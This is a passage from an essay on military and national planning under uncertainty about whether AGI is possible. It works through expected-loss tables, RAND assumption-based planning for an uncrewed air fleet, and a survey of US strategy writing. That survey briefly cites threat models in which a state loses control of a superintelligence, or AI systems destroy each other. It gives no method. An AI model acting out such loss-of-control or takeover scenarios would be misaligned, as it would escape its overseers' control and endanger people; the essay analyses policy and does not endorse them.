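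The argument would also justify preparing for almost anything. Suppose preparation costs 40 units and an unprepared country would lose a million. Preparing then pays if the chance of the threat is above

40 / 1,000,000 = 0.004%

or one in 25,000. Anyone who wants money for defence against some other imagined catastrophe can reach the same result by claiming a large enough loss, and no treasury could pay for all of them. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses it as an objection to taking AI risk seriously and replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reply, but it abandons Sullivan's shortcut, because it depends on an estimate of the probability.

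Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world. They answered that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. AI is different because people can describe mechanisms that could lead to disaster, but some of these start with preparing for AI. A country that prepares for superintelligence may alarm its rivals and provoke the attack it fears.

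Assuming that superintelligence will come is cautious only if the plan treats it as a threat. The same assumption is reckless if it leads a navy to remove crews from its ships because it expects machines to become that good. Sullivan's proposals were more moderate than his premise. He wanted a strategy that defined the risks, influenced how people use AI and included hedges. A government could reasonably do all of that even if it thought superintelligence would probably never exist.

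### Commit, ignore or hedge

A planner needs to estimate losses as well as probabilities to compare all four outcomes and the option of hedging. For example, a navy designing its fleet for 2040 could commit to AI by ordering only uncrewed ships and closing its training schools. It could ignore AI and order only crewed ships. Or it could hedge by ordering crewed ships it could convert later, while running a small uncrewed squadron to gain experience. "Feasible" means that by 2040 machines can run warships alone, reliably and at an acceptable cost. The losses below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the damage from facing a rival's working uncrewed fleet unprepared.

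| Choice | Loss if feasible | Loss if infeasible | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ignore | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hedge | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The expected loss of a choice is the average of its two losses, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the AI is feasible, the expected losses are

- commit: 40 × (1 − p)
- ignore: 100 × p
- hedge: 30 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 + 20p

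Hedging beats ignoring when 10 + 20p is less than 100p, which means p is above 12.5%. It beats committing when 10 + 20p is less than 40 − 40p, which means p is below 50%. So hedging has the lowest expected loss when p is between 12.5% and 50%.

The planner who was 70% confident in an impossibility proof put the chance of feasibility at 15%. With 90% confidence in the proof and the same 50% chance of feasibility if it fails, the result would be 5%. The next table adds the forecasting panel's rough figures and assumes, for simplicity, that the navy needs AGI and is planning for the year shown.

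| Source of the estimate | Feasibility | Commit | Ignore | Hedge | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence in a proof | 5% | 38 | 5 | 11 | Ignore |
| 70% confidence in a proof | 15% | 34 | 15 | 13 | Hedge |
| Panel, by 2039 | 20% | 32 | 20 | 14 | Hedge |
| Panel, by 2050 | 40% | 24 | 40 | 18 | Hedge |
| Panel, by 2065 | 60% | 16 | 60 | 22 | Commit |

A sceptic who is 70% confident that AI is infeasible should make the same choice as an expert who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050. A much more confident sceptic should choose differently, even though both sceptics think AI is probably infeasible.

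Ignoring AI becomes a better choice than hedging when confidence in the proof passes 75%. Nobody can measure confidence in a philosophical argument that precisely, but a small error near the threshold makes little difference to the expected outcome. Ignoring AI is only 2 units worse than hedging if the chance that AI is feasible is 15%, and 2 units better if it is 10%.

Expected loss is an average, and it can mislead a navy just as it misleads a single player in Landgrebe and Smith's gamble. A government that fears the worst outcome can give it extra weight. If it counts the loss of 100 as 200, hedging is better than ignoring when the chance that AI is feasible is above about 5.6%.

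A planner who doesn't trust any of the probabilities can choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice in the same circumstances. In this example, the best choice always has a loss of zero, so the regrets equal the losses. Hedging has the smallest maximum regret, 30, compared with 40 for committing and 100 for ignoring. But this rule favors hedging whether the probability that AI is feasible is 40% or one in a million, and anyone can change the result by claiming a bigger disaster. Sullivan's argument has the same weakness, although the regret rule does count the loss from preparing for nothing.

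The losses matter as much as the probabilities. Each row below changes only the losses it mentions.

| Change to the losses | Hedging has the lowest expected loss when feasibility is |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% to 50% |
| Ignoring costs 50 if feasible, because the navy could catch up later | 33% to 50% |
| Committing costs 200 if infeasible, because the country would have no working fleet | 12.5% to 86% |
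| Hedging costs only 3 if infeasible | 4% to 55% |
| Hedging costs 45 if feasible and 25 if infeasible | Never |

If a failed commitment would leave the country without a fleet, the navy should hedge even if it thinks the AI is 80% likely to work. If hedging is very cheap, even the sceptic with 90% confidence in a proof should hedge, because doing so lowers the expected loss from 5 to 4.35. But an expensive hedge is never the best choice on average, and its maximum regret is 45, compared with 40 for committing. Paying for two complete fleets, one crewed and one uncrewed, may be such a hedge.

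The loss of zero assigned to ignoring AI if it proves infeasible is probably also too low. A rival may believe that the technology works and act on that belief, like the frightened state with its missile submarines. If the loss from ignoring AI is 5 even when AI is infeasible, hedging is better than ignoring it once the chance that AI is feasible exceeds about 7%.

The example also shows how much it is worth to learn whether the AI is feasible. A navy that knew the answer beforehand would choose correctly between committing and ignoring, and would lose nothing. A navy that has to choose when the chance of feasibility is 15% can expect to lose 13 units by hedging. The uncertain navy should therefore be willing to pay up to 13 units for trials that would settle the question in time, and somewhat less for trials that would only improve its estimate. An analyst who had set the chance of feasibility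 to 0 or 1 would have seen no reason to pay for trials.

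## How to plan without settling the question

A planner who decides to hedge still has to work out what to hedge against, when to start and what evidence would justify stopping. Around 1990, RAND researchers developed a method for this, called assumption-based planning, to help the US Army look up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into the future, but trends are a poor guide when the future is very uncertain. The RAND method doesn't require planners to predict whether a technology will work, so they can apply it to AI while experts still disagree.

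### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start with an existing plan and take it through five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, and keep the load-bearing ones.
2. Work out which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them fail within the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
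4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging.

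Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. To find them, Dewar and colleagues ask what would have to be true for each choice in a plan to make sense. When they studied the Army's draft doctrine in 1990, they found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and much of the doctrine depended on it. By contrast, the assumption that the Army would have allies was not load-bearing, because the doctrine would have stayed the same without them. Governments can leave even their main assumptions unstated. According to Military Strategy Magazine, neither the Bush nor the Obama administration set out its strategic assumptions about Afghanistan.

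In step 2, planners ask what could happen, which is a much wider question than what will happen. Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine they had slept for thirty years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should now look like. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman.

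The method works only on a plan that involves hard choices. Dewar and colleagues once tried it on a list of equipment the Army would buy if it had unlimited money, and they learned little because the list covered almost anything that could happen. Similarly, a ministry that plans to buy full fleets of both crewed and uncrewed aircraft has made no risky assumption about AI, though its budget assumptions may be risky.

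### A fleet of uncrewed aircraft

Suppose an air force plans to replace all its crewed fighters with uncrewed ones by 2040 and to close its fighter school in 2030. (The dates and figures in this example are invented.) The plan lists four assumptions:

- In unfamiliar situations, the new aircraft will tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones at least as well as crews do.
- They will keep fighting when an enemy cuts their radio link.
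- Each will cost a third as much as a crewed fighter.
- They will fit into the existing hangars.

Three of the four assumptions are load-bearing. The exception is the one about hangars, because the air force can build more. The decision to close the school also implies an unwritten assumption that the air force will never again need new fighter pilots.

The assumption that machines will be able to tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones is clearly vulnerable. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that no machine can do this in open-ended conditions, machines may not manage it until 2055, or an enemy may invent new tricks faster than engineers can respond. The staff doesn't have to decide which is most likely, because any of them would leave the air force without working fighters in 2040.

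Next, the staff chooses signposts. Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. A manufacturer's demonstration is neither, so the air force needs trials run by people with no stake in the result.

| What the air force watches | The assumption is weaker if | The assumption is stronger if |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly trials against a team that invents new tactics | By 2032 the aircraft still make serious mistakes twice as often as crews | They make no more mistakes than crews two years running |
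| Repairs after a successful trick | A small variation on the trick works within weeks | The team takes longer each year to find a new trick |
| Exercises in an unfamiliar region | The software needs months of new data | It matches local crews within days |
| Missions with the radio link cut | The aircraft abandon most of them | They complete nearly as many as with the link |

No event would prove that machines will never do the job, so one of these signposts has a deadline. If the aircraft still make twice as many serious mistakes in 2032, the air force should act as though the assumption has failed, even though engineers may solve the problem later.

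Signposts can work well in practice. Dewar and colleagues retell an account by Peter Schwartz, who had worked on scenarios for the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for North Atlantic gas and worried that a reformed Soviet Union might flood Europe with cheap gas. Its planners named people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their rise. Shell also cut the platform's cost and refused to buy other oil companies at high prices. When the oil price collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. This is a success story told by a participant, so it is weak evidence of how often signposts work.

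The air force's shaping actions could include paying for research on resisting deception and giving its squadrons different software, so that one trick wouldn't fool the whole fleet. But shaping can help only if the assumption could be true. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, more research won't produce an aircraft that can judge any situation by itself. The air force would have to give the aircraft an easier job, for example by having a pilot choose the targets.

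To find hedges, the staff imagines that it is 2038 and the assumption has failed. The new aircraft keep misidentifying airliners, and the last crewed fighters are due to retire in two years. The staff asks what the air force would wish it had done by then. The air force can't do everything at once, so Dewar and colleagues compare how much warning the planners will get with how long each action takes. In this example, the trials of 2032 give eight years' warning before the last crewed fighters retire.

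| Action | Time it takes | What to do before 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Train more pilots at a working school | 3 years | Wait |
| Rebuild a closed school with experienced instructors | 10 years | Keep a small school open |
| Buy stations for flying the new aircraft by remote control | 3 years | Wait |
| Return stored fighters to service | 2 years | Store retired fighters instead of scrapping them |
| Develop a new crewed fighter | 15 years | Start a design, or accept that there will be none |

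Suppose the air force has 300 fighter pilots and 10% of them leave each year. If it closes the school in 2030, by 2040 it will have

300 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 105

pilots, all of whom trained at least ten years earlier. To keep a permanent core of 100, some of them young, it has to train about ten a year, a third of the number it needs to maintain its present force. If the 2032 trials go badly, this core can provide instructors for a larger school.

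The hedge is still expensive. If the small school, its aircraft and its squadrons take 5% of the air force's budget for fifteen years, they will cost three quarters of a full year's budget. If the uncrewed aircraft succeed, that money will look wasted. The hedge will be easiest to cut after the uncrewed aircraft have performed well for a few years, before anyone knows how they will perform against a determined enemy.

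Hedging can also weaken a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, when standing your ground may prevent an attack but backing away to get a head start may provoke one. Similarly, if an air force keeps ordering crewed fighters, its suppliers may put their best engineers on those, which would make the uncrewed ones more likely to fail.

### Testing a plan in many futures

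Dewar and colleagues generally examine one failed assumption at a time. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and no staff could write a plan for each. But some failures are much more dangerous together. If the new aircraft can't judge targets on their own, a pilot has to do it by radio, which is impossible when an enemy has jammed the signal.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method that uses computers to explore such combinations. Analysts build a model of how a plan performs and run it hundreds or thousands of times under different conditions. They then look for the conditions in which the plan does badly, change the plan and try again. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is, so an AI sceptic and an enthusiast can work from the same results. *Designing a Robust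 Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) proposes using this method for national security policy.

A small example has eight possible futures, depending on whether the AI works, whether the price of uncrewed aircraft rises, and whether an enemy jams their radio links. An air force has 300 units of money. A crewed fighter costs 3 units, and an uncrewed one costs 1, or 1.5 if the price rises. If the AI works, an uncrewed aircraft is worth as much in battle as a crewed one. If it doesn't, a pilot can fly the aircraft by radio, which makes it worth half as much, or nothing if the link is jammed. The air force needs the equivalent of 90 crewed fighters if the AI doesn't work, and 120 if it does, because its rival will then have the AI too.

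The staff compares 100 crewed fighters, an entirely uncrewed fleet, and a mixed fleet of 60 crewed fighters with the rest of the budget spent on uncrewed ones. Where the table shows two figures, the second is for the higher price.

| Future | Needed | All crewed | All uncrewed | Mixed | Mixed, with laser links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works, no jamming | 120 | 100 | 300 / 200 | 180 / 140 | 160 / 126 |
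| AI works, heavy jamming | 120 | 100 | 300 / 200 | 180 / 140 | 160 / 126 |
| AI fails, no jamming | 90 | 100 | 150 / 100 | 120 / 100 | 110 / 93 |
| AI fails, heavy jamming | 90 | 100 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 60 | 110 / 93 |

The crewed fleet is too weak whenever the AI works. The uncrewed and mixed fleets are too weak only if both the AI fails and the enemy jams the radio. To fix this weakness in the mixed fleet, the staff spends 20 units on short-range laser links between its crewed and uncrewed aircraft, which the enemy can't jam. The resulting fleet is strong enough in all eight futures, though it is the strongest of the four in only one. The links can't save the uncrewed fleet because it has no crewed aircraft nearby to connect to.

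The uncrewed fleet is strong enough in six futures out of eight, but its chance of being adequate may not be 75%, because the eight futures may not be equally likely. The results also depend on the model's assumptions. If an uncrewed aircraft flown by a pilot is worth a third of a crewed one instead of half, the linked fleet drops to 82 at the higher price when the AI fails, which is too few. The computer also tests only the conditions people put into it. If nobody thinks to include a software flaw that grounds every uncrewed aircraft at once, the analysis won't show that the linked fleet can't survive one.

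### Buying in stages

An air force can also commit itself gradually by buying one squadron, testing it, and ordering more only if it succeeds. Suppose the full uncrewed fleet costs 100 and will be worth 200 if the AI works and nothing if it doesn't. The chance that it works is 40%. Buying the whole fleet at once has an expected value of

0.4 × 200 − 100 = −20

Suppose a trial squadron costs 15 of the 100 and will show for certain whether the AI works. The air force then spends the other 85 only if it does, and the expected value is

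0.4 × (200 − 85) − 15 = 31

Buying in stages makes a bad bet worthwhile, because the air force can stop after a failed trial, having lost 15. Even if the trial wrongly passes one in five systems that don't work, the expected value is about 21.

But waiting for test results delays the fleet. If the delay halves the value of a working fleet, for example because a rival fields one first, the value of buying in stages falls to −9, and the air force would do better to buy nothing. Tests also help only if officials are willing to act on bad results, and they were not willing to do so with the first pieces of Future Combat Systems.

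The biggest mistake would be to buy the new aircraft in stages while getting rid of the old ones all at once. An air force that closes its school, scraps its fighters and lets its instructors go has made a commitment it can't easily undo, however cautiously it orders the replacements. An air force should retire a crewed squadron only after an uncrewed one has matched it in the yearly trials.

### What the American debate assumes

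Strategists can also use assumption-based planning to compare competing policies. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, applied it to a debate in which strong emotions and deep uncertainty made the options hard to judge. The American debate over preparing for AGI also involves strong emotions and deep uncertainty.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, plan for the arrival of superintelligence. They argue that a state racing to build it threatens its rivals either way, because it may lose control of the machine and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or bombing its data centres, and the threat of sabotage should deter states from racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",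 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that the leading powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities and make it easier for rivals to see what happens inside them. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to strengthen their own armed forces and chip industries.

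They use a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford to warn against dismissing new technology. In 1933 he called harnessing atomic power "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard read his remark and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent sceptic can be badly wrong, but people rarely retell the remarks of sceptics who turned out to be right. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* notes that Schmidt later co-wrote an article urging Americans to stop obsessing over AGI.

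In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AGI within a decade. He uses the term for a machine far more capable than people, which most writers would call superintelligence, and thinks it would completely overturn strategy. He argues that once a machine can write one doctoral dissertation as good as a person's, its owner can run a thousand copies, use their discoveries to improve the machine, and soon produce a million dissertations a week. Existing strategy assumes that people can understand and control their weapons, and he thinks they could not understand or control such a machine. In the story that opens his article, American and Chinese machines destroy each other in 2030, along with nearly all advanced technology.

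This argument is weakest in its jump from one dissertation to a million. Copies of one machine miss the same things, and experiments still take time, as they do in research on detecting submarines. Zweibelson concedes that progress may hit "some permanent wall" just short of AGI, but he offers no plan for that case.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made nearly the opposite case in Foreign Affairs in September 2025. They argue, in text that Vandenbroeck reproduces, that Washington should invest in practical AI and adopt it quickly instead of "dashing for something that might not exist". They criticised, among others, a congressional commission that had called for a Manhattan Project-scale programme to reach AGI first. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports a similar argument, that China has meanwhile concentrated on steady improvement and widespread use,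 especially in robotics.

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another Foreign Affairs article, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman refuse to bet on any one of these views. They ask three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. According to the article's text on Kritik Bakis, people who put frontier research first tend to assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman want a strategy that secures the American lead in several of these worlds and can change as the answers become clearer, which is close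 to robust decision making.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, shows how much experts disagree even when they discuss the same race. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

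James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could test a perfect first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its computers off networks. Karl Mueller argues that leaders may attack anyway if they believe a rival is about to gain such a capability. To prevent this, he suggests protecting AI sites, threatening to retaliate, and offering rivals reassurance or a share of the technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can work, because military and civilian AI look alike. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks.

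Most of these writers disagree about when AGI will come, how dangerous the race to build it is and what pursuing it would cost. Few deny that it is possible. Horowitz and Kahn say only that it might not exist, and Sullivan and Feldman include scenarios in which progress levels off. Others object to the term. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praises the White House for leaving "AGI" out of its AI plan because the term has no clear definition. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directly addresses whether AGI is possible, but says only that nobody knows.

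Jon Lindsay comes closest to an outright denial. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He defines AGI as a single system that surpasses people in every cognitive area, and he thinks the idea rests on a misunderstanding of what people are. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 remark that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". As in his earlier work, he thinks judgement has to come from people. He points out that AI companies, defence contractors and officials all gain from exaggerating the threat. He fears superintelligence less than a financial crash when investors lose faith.

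Interested parties exaggerate, which is a good reason to distrust their forecasts but doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Haugeland's remark doesn't show this either, since a machine might plan a campaign very well for people who do care about the result. Lindsay admits that he can't do justice to the deeper questions in a short essay. His denial is also narrower than it sounds, because an air force could replace its pilots without a machine that surpasses people at everything.

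### Which advice would survive impossibility

For each recommendation, a planner can ask what would happen if governments followed it and AGI turned out to be impossible.

| Recommendation | Who makes it | If AGI is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence | Hendrycks and colleagues | Could start a war over a machine nobody can build |
| Keep dangerous AI from terrorists and make more chips at home | Hendrycks and colleagues | Still useful |
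| Rethink strategy as a contest over AGI | Zweibelson | Mostly wasted |
| Race faster and more openly to end the uncertainty | Kreps | The uncertainty may never end |
| Set common safety standards | Brundage | Still useful |
| Make military AI recognisable | Vaynman and Volpe | Still useful |
| Protect AI sites and reassure rivals | Mueller | Useful while rivals believe in AGI |
| Adopt practical AI quickly | Horowitz and Kahn | Useful where the AI is reliable enough |

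The advice that holds whether or not AGI is possible concerns AI that already exists or what rivals believe. Terrorists could use a model far short of AGI to attack a power grid, and countries that depend on Taiwan for advanced chips would be vulnerable even if AI never improved again. But Horowitz and Kahn's advice doesn't protect an army from the problem Bishop raises. If AI will always make gross errors, an army that adopts it quickly for the wrong tasks will face those errors sooner.

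Following useful advice can still cost too much. A chip factory is an expensive hedge, and a government that justifies building them by the prospect of superintelligence may build more than the country needs for today's AI. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) defend preparing for a crisis on the grounds that leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001, for example, upset President Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. This argument supports preparing for surprises in general, but it gives no reason to spend more on AGI than on other possible surprises.

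Sabotage is the hardest recommendation to reverse. If a government bombs a rival's data centre and later learns that nobody could have built superintelligence there, it can't undo the attack or the war that may follow. Keeping its flying school open to train pilots it turns out not to need would only lose it some money. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough, but a threat works only if the government is prepared to carry it out. Their proposal to make data centres more open to rivals would be worth adopting whether or not superintelligence is possible, because inspectors might discover how far a project is from what outsiders fear.

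Kreps's argument is most troubling if AGI is impossible, because the uncertain period that she considers most dangerous would then never end. No government could ever prove that its rival wasn't about to succeed. Governments would see each new model as a step towards AGI and treat any disappointment as a delay. Rivals could limit the danger by agreeing in advance on dated milestones, such as tasks that a system on the way to AGI should manage by 2035. If no known system could do them by then, both sides would have a reason to relax, though neither could be certain that the other wasn't hiding one that could.
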